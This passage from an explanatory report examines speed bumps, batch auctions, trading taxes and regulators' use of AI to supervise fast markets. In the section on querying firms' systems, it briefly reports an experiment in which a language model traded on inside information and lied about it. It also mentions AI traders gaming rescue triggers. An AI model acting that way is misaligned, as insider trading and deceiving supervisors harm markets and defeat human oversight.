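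Indriawan and colleagues also measured how far the price moved against market makers in the 15 seconds after a trade. This loss rose by 36% under continuous trading, as the theory of stale quotes predicts. Market makers' other costs and profits fell by 11%, perhaps because they could resell shares at any moment instead of waiting for the next auction. The two effects cancelled out in the least traded third of the shares, but in the busiest shares the rise in losses to faster traders was larger than the fall in other costs and profits.

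The overall difference was small. An investor who bought NT$100,000 of shares and later sold them paid roughly NT$11 more than before, on top of about NT$300 in tax on the sale. Prices did not become clearly more or less accurate.

Between 2010 and 2014, Taiwan had shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to five in four steps. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that the market improved overall. Together, the studies suggest that investors gained from the shorter intervals but gained little, if anything, when Taiwan removed the remaining five-second interval. None examined whether firms tested their programs more carefully under the auctions, which is the benefit that matters most for human control.

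### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a short delay that a venue deliberately adds to incoming orders. The best known is at IEX, a US stock exchange, where orders travel through 61 kilometres of cable before they reach the matching engine. WatersTechnology's *IEX Hits Back at NYSE, Nasdaq* gives the delay as 350 microseconds in each direction. A person's fastest reaction takes more than 500 times as long.

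A delay that applies equally to everyone does not end a race, because whoever would have arrived first still does. Many orders on IEX are hidden and pegged, which means IEX changes their price automatically when the best price on other exchanges changes. IEX's delay works because these price changes skip the cable, so IEX can update a pegged order before a sniper's order arrives. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) reports that about 80% of IEX's trading was hidden in this way.

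When IEX became a full exchange in 2016, it moved shares onto the new system in alphabetical order, which let researchers compare shares that had moved with those that had not. Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, found that trading costs fell on average. Markets Media's *SEC's Hu Says IEX Helps Market Quality* reports that Hu saw this finding as a first step in building the evidence. But IEX had already used the same delay as a private venue, so part of the fall in costs may have occurred because other venues could no longer ignore its best prices once it became an exchange.

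Other speed bumps, called asymmetric, delay orders that would trade immediately but let market makers cancel theirs without waiting. The German derivatives exchange Eurex began testing one in options in June 2019. The most closely studied is on TSX Alpha, a small Canadian venue that reopened on 21 September 2015 with a random delay of one to three milliseconds. Traders could avoid the delay by paying a higher fee for orders that only add to the book, which usually had to be for at least 500 shares.

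Suppose a pension fund wants 3,000 shares, and six venues each show 500 for sale. The fund sends an order to all six at once. Fast market makers on Alpha see the trades on the other five venues and cancel their own offers while the fund's order is still waiting. Chen and colleagues found that after the change, market makers cancelled about two-thirds of the shares displayed on Alpha once buying or selling began, up from 15%. At that rate, the fund would get about 170 of Alpha's 500 shares.

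Alpha's fast market makers earned over a cent more per share. Market makers elsewhere lost more to well-informed traders, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened by about 0.2 cents across the Canadian market. Fast market makers also earned more on Alpha than on CX2, a rival venue with the same kind of fees but no delay, while slower ones did worse. This kind of delay therefore keeps speed valuable, because a market maker can use the extra milliseconds only if it is quick enough to see what is happening on other venues.

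Alpha also changed its fees on the same day, so the effect of the delay is hard to isolate. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) calls the evidence mixed and cites another study of Alpha that found no direct effect on the gap between prices. An executive of Alpha's owner called some of the earlier research "suspect" in Markets Media's *IIROC Finds Speed Bumps Healthy Markets*, a report on a more favourable study by Canadian regulators. Alpha handled only about 5% of Canadian trades, so this evidence doesn't show what would happen if a country's main exchange introduced a similar delay. In 2023 TSX replaced the random delay with a fixed one-millisecond delay (TSX, 2023).

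### Resting times, cancellation fees and taxes

A minimum resting time forbids traders to cancel an order until it has been in the order book for a set period. It would end the practice of posting and withdrawing quotes within milliseconds. But it restricts market makers without restricting snipers, the fast traders who trade against outdated quotes. When news arrives, a market maker that has just posted a quote cannot withdraw it, so even slow rivals can trade against it. The market maker will therefore probably quote worse prices or offer fewer shares.

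Fees on cancelled orders make the same behaviour expensive instead of banning it. Italy has charged such a levy since 2013. If a firm changes or cancels more than 60% of a day's orders within half a second of placing them, it pays 0.02% of the value of the orders above that share. A firm that sends €100 million of orders and cancels €90 million of them that quickly pays 0.02% of €30 million, or €6,000. Hardly anyone who enters orders by hand would cancel that quickly, so the levy affects almost only automated trading. However, a program can avoid it by waiting slightly longer before cancelling.

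These fees may drive away traders whom other investors need. In 2012 Canada's market regulator began charging firms for every message they sent, including cancellations. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that the number of messages fell by about 30% and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened by about 9%. Market makers cancel many orders as they revise their quotes, and they passed the cost on.

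A transaction tax applies to completed trades. Even a tiny tax could stop much of the arbitrage between the E-mini and the fund that tracks the same index. At an index level of 1,100, one E-mini contract is worth $55,000, so a 0.01% tax would be $5.50. The median arbitrage profit in the data was about $4. Someone who holds the contract for a year would barely notice the tax, but a market maker that earns $12.50 by buying a contract and selling it again would pay $11 in tax on the two trades.

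Governments usually exempt market makers for this reason. In 2012 France introduced a 0.2% tax on purchases of shares in large French companies, and it has since raised the rate to 0.4%. The tax applies to shares the buyer still owns at the end of the day. High-frequency traders usually sell everything they bought that day before the market closes, so they pay nothing. France therefore added a separate 0.01% levy on rapid cancellations, but it covers only firms operating in France, so a firm in London could trade the same shares without paying it.

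Jean-Edouard Colliard and Peter Hoffmann found that the French tax on purchases reduced trading and made the market somewhat worse for those who remained. They found no sign that the traders it drove out were mainly harmful ones. Taiwan's experience also counts against relying on taxes. Taiwan taxed share sales at 0.3%, with a reduced rate for market makers, throughout the period that Indriawan and colleagues studied, yet market makers' losses to faster traders rose when continuous trading began.

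### How long a person would need

The table shows what a person could do during each of several delays. The last column estimates how far the price of a $100 share would typically move in that time, assuming it moves about 1% over a 6.5-hour trading day. The typical move grows with the square root of time, so a delay four times as long only doubles it.

| Delay | Example | What a person could do | Typical price move |
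|---|---|---|---|
| 350 microseconds | IEX | Nothing | 0.01 cents |
| 3 milliseconds | TSX Alpha's longest delay | Nothing | 0.04 cents |
| Half a second | Proposed batch auctions | Press a button on an expected signal | 0.5 cents |
| 5 seconds | Taiwan until 2020 | Respond to a simple alarm | 1.5 cents |
| 1 minute | No major exchange | Check an unusual order | 5 cents |
| 15 minutes | US market-wide halts | Look for news and consult colleagues | 20 cents |

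A useful review of a trade would therefore take at least a minute. In that time, the price of a heavily traded share typically moves by more than the cent or two between its buying and selling prices. A market maker that could trade only once a minute would want to be paid for the risk of such moves.

*On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks* (Jagannathan, 2019) estimates the effects of such long intervals by replaying every order for one large Indian company's shares from April to June 2006 through simulated auctions. With an auction every second, prices and trades were almost the same as in the real, continuous market. Trading volume fell by about 20% with an auction every minute, and by about 40% with one every 15 minutes.

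The price crashed twice in that period, and one-minute auctions made both crashes milder. On 22 May, the worse of the two days, the highest price was about 30% above the lowest in the real market but only about 14% above it in the replay. Longer intervals help because they leave more buyers in the book. Jagannathan illustrates this with four orders:

- One buyer wants 500 shares at up to $200, and another wants 100 at up to $100.
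- One seller offers 100 shares at $100 or more, and another offers 500 at $200 or more.

An auction sells 500 shares to one buyer at $200 and leaves a second buyer, who bid $100, waiting. If someone then sells in a panic, they can still get $100. In continuous trading, the second buyer may already have traded with a seller asking $100, and the first buyer with a seller asking $200. This leaves the book empty, and the panicked seller may get only $1. The book empties in two-thirds of the sequences in which the four orders could arrive. Accenture's order book also emptied in the flash crash, though mainly because market makers had withdrawn.

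The replay assumes that people would have sent the same orders to a slower market, which they would not, and it does not test whether prices would still have reflected news as accurately. A slower market would also have hurt the smallest traders, who would have lost about two-thirds more on the crash days than they did, partly because some of them had been earning money by buying from people who were desperate to sell.

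Even holding auctions only once a minute would not let a person review each trade. A firm that trades 500 different shares would take part in 500 auctions a minute, leaving one reviewer about an eighth of a second for each. With auctions every 15 minutes, the reviewer would have less than two seconds. The firm would have to hire hundreds of reviewers or, more likely, let a program place the orders and have people monitor it.

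Long delays therefore make more sense in an emergency than in routine trading. Jagannathan suggests that the interval between auctions could depend on market conditions. A venue could run an auction every half second on an ordinary day and lengthen the interval to a minute when the order book becomes thin. Traders might rush to sell before the interval changed, as they may before a trading halt, but they would know that another auction was only a minute away.

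### What fast trading does for investors

Defenders of fast trading say it has made investing cheaper. *The Need for Speed* (Woodward, 2017) cites a study in which the gap between the prices investors paid and received for Dutch shares fell by 15% after a large high-frequency trader entered the market. It also cites a study which found that fast market makers in Sweden made prices less volatile. Fast traders also keep the prices of related assets in line. Citadel Securities adds that investors in a continuous market can see firm prices and trade against them at once, while investors in an auction have to wait to find out whether their orders have traded.

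Advocates of batch auctions accept most of this but deny that it depends on the race for speed. Computers made market making cheaper than it had been with people, and they could still quote prices in a batch auction. A machine that reacts in 20 microseconds does little more for a pension fund than one that takes 40, but it takes money from slower market makers, who recover it by charging investors more. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) cites estimates that races to hit stale quotes account for about a fifth of trading volume and raise trading costs by 17% to 33%, depending on the measure.

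Advocates of auctions have the better argument on price accuracy when the intervals are short. A half-second delay in share prices doesn't affect a company's decision to build a factory, and prices in Jagannathan's one-second auctions were almost identical to the real ones. Defenders of continuous trading are more convincing when they say that market makers need to resell quickly, because Taiwan's market makers did seem to benefit from doing so. For investors, the choice between continuous trading and fast auctions matters less than either side suggests. The stronger reason to prefer auctions is that they might lead to more careful programming, though nobody has measured this effect.

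### Who could make everyone wait

A trading venue could introduce batch auctions now if the authorities agreed, but Budish, Lee and Shim explain why the big exchanges do not want to. US stock exchanges charge very little for trading, on average a hundredth of a cent per share to each side. They earn far more from selling fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. These services brought in between $675 million and $790 million in 2015 and, the economists estimate, $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion in 2022. Few firms would pay for them if batch auctions ended the race to trade first.

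In their model, the first exchange to adopt batch auctions would attract all the trading, because investors would get better prices there. It could charge a substantial fee until its rivals copied it. Competition would then push fees back to almost nothing, and no exchange could make money from selling speed. The exchanges are in a prisoner's dilemma, like the two trading firms in the earlier example, but the exchanges benefit from the race and can keep it going if none of them adopts batch auctions.

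Suppose, using invented numbers, that an exchange earns $100 million a year from speed and could earn $600 million a year as the only one with batch auctions. If rivals need three months to copy it, it earns $150 million and then nothing. It would do better to keep its $100 million a year. If the law protected it from imitators for two years, it would earn $1.2 billion, which may be worth more than the income it gave up. Budish, Lee and Shim therefore suggest that regulators offer a period of protection instead of ordering every exchange to switch. They roughly estimate that one to two years might be enough to attract a newcomer, which has no income from speed to lose.

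Investors could in theory pay for such an exchange themselves, but the race costs them only about 0.005% of what they trade, or $5 on a trade of $100,000. That is too little for any one investor to act on, though it adds up to billions of dollars a year for the firms and exchanges that share it.

The history of speed bumps fits this account. Newcomers and small exchanges proposed them, and large ones resisted. When IEX applied to become an exchange, the New York Stock Exchange objected that IEX's delay broke the rule requiring immediate access to displayed prices and gave an unfair advantage to IEX's own broker. The SEC approved IEX on 17 June 2016, and WatersTechnology's *Slowdown Showdown* reported that several objectors were soon planning delays of their own. The New York exchange was one of them. WatersTechnology's *NYSE Proposes 350-Microsecond Speed Bump for NYSE American* reported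 that it proposed a delay as long as IEX's for NYSE American, a smaller market it owned. The Chicago Stock Exchange, which had very little business to lose, went further in 2017 by proposing an asymmetric delay that would have protected market makers from sniping. Larger exchanges opposed it. The New York exchange's parent company then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018.

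The SEC could order all US stock exchanges to slow down, but it has shown little interest in doing so. Mary Jo White, its chair in 2014, said she was "wary of prescriptive regulation" that tried to identify the best trading speed. According to Markets Media, SEC staff treat a delay of less than a millisecond as too short to matter. A US exchange therefore has a strong reason to keep any delay below that limit, which is about 200 times shorter than a human reaction, if it wants its prices to keep their legal protection.

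The European Union came closer to imposing a delay. In 2012 the European Parliament voted for a minimum resting time of half a second on all orders. Member states did not accept it, and the law they agreed with Parliament in 2014 instead required venues to limit the ratio of orders to completed trades and allowed them to charge more for cancelled orders. Europe may not have lost much, because resting times expose market makers to snipers.

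Countries that act alone risk losing business. Sweden taxed share trades made through Swedish brokers in the 1980s, and by 1990 more than half of the trading in Swedish shares had moved to London. Sweden abolished the tax in 1991. Britain's tax on share purchases has lasted much longer, because it applies to shares in British companies wherever they trade. A government can copy this design for taxes, but not so easily for batch auctions or resting times, because these are rules about how a venue operates and don't cover trades of the same share on venues abroad.

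Futures should be easier to control, because most trading in a contract such as the E-mini takes place on one exchange. The CFTC's proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) would have made more fast traders register, test their algorithms, apply pre-trade controls and keep their source code for officials to inspect without a court order. Firms objected most strongly to the last requirement, because their code is their most valuable secret. The CFTC softened that requirement in 2016 but abandoned the whole proposal in 2020. Regulation AT would not have slowed trading, so a rule that made speed unprofitable would probably meet even stronger resistance.

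## Letting supervisors use machines of their own

Authorities that will not slow the markets down can try to act faster themselves. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that the authorities have little choice. Jon Danielsson is a co-director of the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann is an economist at the Bank of Canada. They think supervisors are already losing an arms race with the firms under their oversight, and they want the authorities to have their own AI.

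### How long people take

Officials took nearly five months to publish their final report on the flash crash, and almost five years to arrest Navinder Sarao, who had traded the E-mini from London. On the day of the crash, Sarao ran a program that kept large sell orders a few steps above the lowest offer and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they would hardly ever trade. Other traders saw far more contracts for sale than anyone meant to sell. Placing orders with the intention of cancelling them is called spoofing. US prosecutors said these orders were worth about $200 million and that the program had changed or replaced them 19,000 times.

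British police arrested Sarao in April 2015. He pleaded guilty the following year, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in prison and a year of home confinement. Economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash, and he had switched the program off a few minutes before the worst of it.

Better software would have removed only part of this delay. The exchange had a record of every order and had questioned Sarao about his trading before the crash. The CFTC got its lead from another trader, who had noticed the pattern while studying order data from the day of the crash. A program could have found the pattern years earlier, but someone would still have had to act on it.

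For shares, the authorities had no single complete record to search. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) shows how long it took to create one. On 26 May 2010, within three weeks of the crash, the SEC proposed a database that would track every order in US shares and share options from entry to trade or cancellation, across all venues. It adopted the rule in 2012 and in 2016 approved the exchanges' plan for carrying it out. The exchanges, which had to build the system jointly, replaced their first contractor in 2019 and reported the system complete in July 2024.

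The Consolidated Audit Trail can reveal activity that older records could not, such as spoofing, where the evidence lies in cancelled orders. The system the SEC had relied on since the 1980s covers only completed trades. But the new system has cost much more than planned. In 2016 the SEC expected it to take in about 15 trillion records a year and cost $56 million. It took in 154 trillion in 2024, and the exchanges initially budgeted $248 million for 2025, then cut the 2026 budget to $156 million.

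The system is also still slow. Firms report each day's orders by 8 a.m. the following day. Officials can see the raw data a day later, but the corrected version, which links the steps of each order together, reaches them only on the sixth day after the trade. Since January 2026 the system no longer has to hold customers' names, for privacy reasons, so officials can follow a customer's trades under a code but must ask brokers who the customer is. It does not cover futures, so if it had existed in 2010, it would not have recorded the mutual fund's sale of E-mini contracts or Sarao's orders.

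In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking the system over from the exchanges and paying for it with money from Congress. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), firms would have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. If one firm's clock ran 50 milliseconds fast and another's 50 milliseconds slow, their timestamps for the same moment would differ by a tenth of a second, and many races are over in a few milliseconds. An exchange's own log shows the order in which messages reached it, but nobody could reliably reconstruct a race across several firms from clocks this imprecise.

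### From a trillion events to a case

FINRA does much of the daily surveillance of US share trading and runs hundreds of surveillance programs, according to FINRA's *Technology*. Traditionally, each program checked trades against rules that people had written. By early 2022 FINRA had moved most of its search for market manipulation to deep learning, in which a neural network learns the pattern from examples.

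FINRA's *Deep Learning* (2022), an interview with two leaders of that project, describes the steps. Staff collect past cases of manipulation and present the trading data in much the same form as the charts analysts examine. The network learns to pick out similar activity and raises an alert when it finds some. Analysts review all the alerts, and investigators take up those that look serious. The analysts and data scientists then decide together which examples to add or remove before they retrain the network. FINRA chose not to let it retrain itself.

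The method's builders acknowledged two weaknesses. They had few examples of some kinds of manipulation and had to construct more. They also had no written rules to check the network's decisions against, which made testing harder. A manipulator who invents a new technique may therefore go unnoticed until a person recognises the technique.

The number of events has grown much faster than the number of suspected offences that FINRA refers to the SEC, other regulators and the police. The figures up to 2024 come from FINRA's *Key Statistics* and those for 2025 from its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), which may count referrals slightly differently.

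| Year | Market events a day (billions) | Referrals in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 315 | 1,781 |
| 2021 | 337 | 1,651 |
| 2022 | 521 | 1,615 |
| 2023 | 546 | 1,935 |
| 2024 | 716 | 1,369 |
| 2025 | 885 | 1,729 |

In 2025 FINRA made roughly one referral for every 128 billion market events. No human staff could search that much data, so this kind of supervision would be impossible without automation. But the number of events nearly tripled in five years, while the number of referrals stayed about level. This may be because most of the extra events were harmless changes to quotes. Investigators may also be able to handle only so many cases, in which case faster alerts would lengthen the queue without catching more offenders.

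Other authorities are less far along, or publish less. The SEC's MIDAS tool gathers order and price data from the exchanges' feeds. In August 2025 the SEC (2025) set up a task force under its chief AI officer, Valerie Szczepanik, to spread the use of AI through the agency. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* (2026) suggests that AI could help an agency with limited resources in surveillance, inspections and enforcement, though this has yet to be shown in practice.

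In Britain, firms must report their trades to the FCA by the end of the next working day and must tell it about suspicious orders. In 2024 the FCA invited companies to spend three months testing whether AI could detect market abuse that existing methods miss. Supervisors at the European Central Bank use a program called Athena to search and sort banks' documents. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, built a prototype called Rio that turns live data from currency markets into measures of how easy it is to trade. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reported in December that agencies were using AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications.

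In all of these uses, a person still decides whether an alert becomes an investigation and whether an investigation becomes a charge.

### Why some economists want more

This kind of surveillance catches offenders after the event. Danielsson and Uthemann are more worried about runs, in which investors rush to sell assets or withdraw money because they expect others to do the same. Their model shows how speed could make runs more likely.

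Each investor either runs or stays. Running earns nothing, while staying costs *c* and brings in *b* if the system survives. The system fails if the share of investors who run reaches its resilience, *θ*, a number between 0 and 1. An investor at the tipping point treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance that the system survives is then *θ*, so staying is worth *θ* × *b* − *c* on average. This is zero when *θ* equals *c*/*b*, and investors run if resilience is any lower.

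Now suppose that people who try to run get out in time only with probability *p*, while AI systems always do. If AI systems make up a share *μ* of investors, the tipping point becomes:

*θ*\* = (*c*/*b*) × [(1 − *μ*) × *p* + *μ*]

If *c*/*b* is 0.4 and *p* is 0.5, both invented values, the tipping point is 0.2 when all investors are human. It rises to 0.3 when half of them are AI and to 0.4 when all of them are. A system with a resilience of 0.25 would survive with only human investors but collapse in the other two cases.

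The model shows the direction of the effect but not its size, because Danielsson and Uthemann do not estimate *c*, *b* or *p* from data. This part of the model depends on how reliably investors can get out, not on AI being clever. If everyone found it harder to leave, *p* would apply to all of them and the tipping point would fall back to 0.2. The formula therefore supports slowing exits as much as speeding up supervisors.

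Their other two mechanisms depend more on AI itself. Systems that read the market more accurately make investors' behaviour more uniform, so either almost nobody runs or almost everybody does. Systems trained on the same data may also treat the same news as the signal to leave.

### Lending that starts by itself

Central banks usually stop a run by lending to firms that cannot borrow elsewhere, and officials often meet to decide whether to lend. Danielsson and Uthemann fear that the run will be over before a committee has met. They propose lending facilities that start automatically under conditions the central bank announces in advance.

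The announcement itself should help. Suppose investors would profit from a joint rush to sell only if a bond fell from $100 to below $80. If they know that the central bank will start lending at $90 and expect this to stop the fall, they have less reason to join the rush. People would still choose the trigger, the price of the loans and the total amount, but they would no longer decide on the day whether to lend.

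The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank shows the appeal of automatic lending. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion, and they had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. Customers did this with phones and computers, without AI. The bank had not made the arrangements it needed to borrow enough from the Federal Reserve in time. But losses on the bank's bonds had nearly matched its capital, so an automatic facility might have lent billions to a bank that was going to fail anyway. Unlike a trigger based on prices, an official can ask whether a borrower is bankrupt or only short of cash.

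People have also intervened in time when a crisis took days. The Bank of England began buying British government bonds on 28 September 2022, five days after a budget announcement sent their prices tumbling, which gave enough time to pension funds that had been forced to sell. The case for automatic lending therefore depends on how many future crises will take minutes. So far, the evidence on this comes mainly from models and from brief crashes like the one in 2010.

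### Asking firms' machines what they would do

A central bank deciding on a rescue would like to know how firms will respond. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest linking the authority's AI directly to the firms' systems. The authority's system might query each firm's system for what the firm would sell if government bonds fell by 10%. It would add up the sales, estimate how much further they would push down the price, and repeat the query with the lower price until the responses stopped changing. Officials could test several policies this way before choosing one.

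The Bank of England has done something similar by hand. About 50 firms took part in its system-wide exploratory scenario, which began in June 2023 and included two rounds of questions. The final report came out in November 2024. Machines could run many more rounds in far less time. In an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Danielsson and Uthemann say the link is technically straightforward.

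Getting truthful answers may be harder. The two economists themselves cite an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which a language model, told to make money and obey securities law, traded on inside information and then lied about it. A firm could also tune its system to reassure the supervisor. Officials could check the answers by comparing what each system said it would do with what the firm did the next time prices fell, and could penalise the firm for large differences.

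Supervisors would also need to know which systems exist. Danielsson and Uthemann propose a register in which firms list the AI they use in critical functions, how they trained it and who supplied it. This is their least ambitious idea and probably their most useful, because supervisors could use it to see how many firms depend on the same model, even if the other ideas were never built.

### A copy of the financial system

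A simulation could test rules that do not exist yet, whereas questions to firms reveal only what their current systems would do. In 2014 Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, imagined a set of screens that would track money around the world in close to real time, as forecasters track the weather. Others would go further and build a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the financial system with thousands of artificial banks, funds and traders, which supervisors would keep up to date with real data. Supervisors could try several thresholds for halting trading in the copy before setting the real one. Project Logos, the experiment with AI traders, is a small step in this direction.

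Nasdaq tried a simpler simulation in the late 1990s, before US exchanges cut the steps in which share prices move. The results suggested that smaller steps could, under some conditions, widen the gap between buying and selling prices. When one-cent steps arrived in 2001, the gap narrowed. The simulation had identified a risk worth watching, but Nasdaq could not use it to estimate how likely that risk was. Simulating the whole financial system would be much harder than simulating one exchange, because traders change their behaviour as soon as the rules change. But nobody would have to act on the results, so this proposal takes no decisions away from people.

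### Public goals inside a trading program

Supervisors could also try to change what trading systems want to achieve. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, suggested in a 2024 speech that firms could train AI traders to follow regulators' rules as a kind of constitution, as well as to make money. In its simplest form, the system would maximise:

profit − *λ* × harm to the market

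Here *λ* (lambda) is the price that an authority puts on harm. Suppose a fast sale would earn $10,000 more than a slow one but push a share's price down by an extra 2%. If *λ* is $4,000 for each percentage point, the penalty is $8,000 and the system sells fast. If *λ* is $6,000, the penalty is $12,000 and the system sells slowly. The mutual fund's algorithm in the flash crash in effect had a *λ* of zero, because it ignored price.

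People would decide how to measure harm and how heavily to penalise it, and leave each trade to the machine. If every firm had to use the same penalty weight *λ*, none would lose business by being careful, which answers the argument from competition. But a firm that secretly used a lower *λ* would earn more, so supervisors would need to inspect its code or test its behaviour, and firms fought hard against giving the CFTC access to their code. A system could also move the harm to where nobody measures it, for example by selling futures if the penalty covers only shares.

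### When firms learn the rule

Any automatic rescue gives firms something to exploit. A fund with $10 million of its own money might want to survive the worst fall it considers possible. If that is 20%, it can hold assets worth $50 million. If it expects an automatic lending facility to stop any fall at 10%, it can borrow more and hold $100 million. The fund is then no safer than before, and it will have twice as much to sell if the facility fails. Software that learns by trial and error might find subtler methods, such as buying something that will rise when the lending starts and then pushing a price down far enough to trigger the lending.

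Danielsson and Uthemann warn that AI systems may anticipate circuit breakers and other fixed rules and get around them. This concern also applies to the fixed rule they propose. Their best defence is that a facility is announced partly so that investors will anticipate it, since those who expect it have less reason to run.

The standard remedy comes from Walter Bagehot, editor of *The Economist*, who advised central banks in 1873 to lend freely in a panic, but at a high interest rate and against good collateral. Firms would still take an expensive loan in an emergency, but they would have little reason to cause an emergency to get one. Central banks could also keep the trigger secret or vary it at random, but uncertainty about the rescue would bring back some of the fear that causes runs. No rule can be both fully reassuring and impossible to plan around, so a sensible facility would probably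 combine a public trigger with a high interest rate and separate limits on how much firms may borrow.

### Less money and the same suppliers

According to the Systemic Risk Centre article, a good private AI system costs hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions, and most authorities will probably find it nearly impossible to raise that much. Danielsson and Uthemann report in *Taking advantage of AI* that the bank JP Morgan alone spends over $1 billion a year on AI. FINRA's total expenses in 2025 were $1.7 billion, and it offered staff money to leave that year.

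A supervisor does not have to win trades, however, so it can often do its job with fewer resources than a trading firm. It can order a firm to hand over data or stop trading, which no rival can do. The Consolidated Audit Trail also lets US officials see activity across all brokers, which no single firm can. Supervisors are at a disadvantage in understanding how firms' models work, because each firm knows its own and supervisors know few.

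Buying AI from a commercial supplier would save money, but the supervisor could then miss the same dangers as the firms it oversees. Suppose a firm's model and the supervisor's each miss one dangerous situation in 20. If the two models fail independently, both miss the same situation only once in 400 cases, but if they are the same model, that rises to once in 20. Danielsson and Uthemann expect firms' systems to resemble one another because they come from a few suppliers and learn from similar data. They also expect AI to be least reliable in crises, so a supervisor that shares its firms' supplier would lack an independent check on their models when those models are most likely to fail.

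They suggest working with domestic suppliers, over which the authority has some legal control. They also suggest federated learning, in which several authorities train a shared model on their own data and exchange only the model's internal settings. This could help where the law forbids authorities to share records. They are too confident, however, that nobody could recover the data from the settings. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han showed that an outsider can sometimes reconstruct training examples from the updates participants exchange.

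### Who signs the decision

Some of these proposals call for automatic decisions that existing law does not allow. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that people have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks to fine them for fraud, so no program could impose such a fine. In an emergency, the Federal Reserve can lend to firms other than banks only with the Treasury Secretary's approval and, normally, the votes of five of its governors. Congress would have to change the law before such lending could start automatically.

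Legislators can authorise a machine to act, as they do when they approve rules that exchanges apply automatically. But anyone harmed by a mistake needs to know who is responsible, and the official who switched the system on, the supplier and the developers could each blame the others. In Britain, a senior manager at a bank can be fined for careless oversight, but the law largely protects the FCA from paying damages unless it acted in bad faith.

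Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a public authority removes its own reviewers. From 2015 it calculated welfare debts automatically from averaged incomes, with little of the checking that staff had done before. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.8 billion from more than 400,000 people before it abandoned the method in 2019. The scheme used simple arithmetic and no AI. Officials were under no pressure from faster rivals, and they saved money by leaving the checks out.

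That is the strongest evidence that people could disappear from supervision as they did from trading, and for more ordinary reasons. How far it applies depends on the task. World Commerce Review's *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* sets out six questions that Danielsson and Uthemann would ask before an authority uses AI. Catching manipulators and rescuing firms get very different answers:

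| Question | Flagging suspicious trades | Lending in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Is there enough data? | Plenty of trades, fewer proven cases | Few crises, all different |
| Are the rules fixed? | Mostly | Governments often change them mid-crisis |
| Are the objectives clear? | Fairly | No, because a rescue has winners and losers |
| Does the authority decide alone? | Until a case reaches court | Often not |
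| Is someone responsible for mistakes? | The official who brings the case | Hard to say |
| Could a mistake be catastrophic? | Rarely | Yes |

By these tests, AI belongs in surveillance and should not decide on rescues. An automatic facility can pass only if it contains no AI and follows a short public rule. It is then another limit that people set in advance, like a circuit breaker.

Enforcement can keep people involved because it does not depend on speed. A fine deters almost as well if an official spends a month checking it. But people no longer see what the machine does not flag. FINRA's analysts review each alert, and they rely on the network to screen out the remaining hundreds of billions of events a day. They could recover a little control by regularly examining a random sample of the trades that raised no alert.

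## Whether competition really does remove people

Limits set in advance, slower markets and automated supervision are all responses to the claim that competition pushes people out of market decisions. Researchers can test this claim most easily in the race to trade on stale quotes, because an exchange's computers record whose order arrived first. Decisions that take minutes or days are recorded in much less detail, and the claim is more doubtful for them.

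### Counting races in London

An ordinary order book record shows only the messages that changed the book. It omits snipers who arrive too late, so for years economists could see who won races but not who lost. The FCA then used its legal powers to obtain every message that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange, and every reply, for 43 trading days between August and October 2015. Aquilina and colleagues searched these 2.2 billion messages, which covered the 350 largest listed British companies.

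They counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market. At least one had to be trying to trade, since two market makers cancelling their quotes are not competing. One had to succeed and another fail.

The messages also had to arrive at the same time. No two arrive at exactly the same instant, so the economists counted messages as simultaneous if the second firm could not have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and send out the result, and the fastest firms needed at least 29 more to react. If a second message arrived within about 180 microseconds of the first, its sender must have been reacting to the same news. The limit changed with the exchange's processing time, up to a maximum of 500 microseconds.

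Each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. In the median race, the winner beat the first loser by 46 microseconds. A share's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22% of the trading volume. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because it had passed through a slightly slower entry computer.

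Six firms won 82% of the races and lost about as many, as the model of equally fast firms predicts. The total at stake in Britain was about £60 million a year. The worldwide estimate of $5 billion is much less certain, because it extends results from one exchange to all the others and depends on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. With limits between 50 microseconds and 3 milliseconds, the estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

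A person's fastest reaction takes more than 4,000 times as long as the median winning margin in a race between trading firms. Such races account for about a fifth of the trading in Britain's largest shares, and no firm could have won one while having a person approve the order. Programs also made many of the other trades, but not in races.

The average race was worth only about £2, which suggests another reason why people don't make these trades themselves. If a trader costs a firm £120 an hour, one minute of their attention costs as much as the average race is worth. Even if batch auctions made speed worthless, no firm would pay people to make decisions this small. Slower markets could therefore leave more time for testing and monitoring without bringing back human approval of each trade.

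Races continued after 2015. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) examined 120 American shares from 2010 to 2023 and found an average of 68 opportunities for latency arbitrage per share per day, and a maximum of 1,211. That average is far below the FTSE 100's but close to the 70 races a day in the next 250 British companies, and the American sample also includes smaller companies. The methods also differ, since the American researchers inferred opportunities from changes in quotes, while the London data recorded firms' failed attempts.

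### How much trading is automatic

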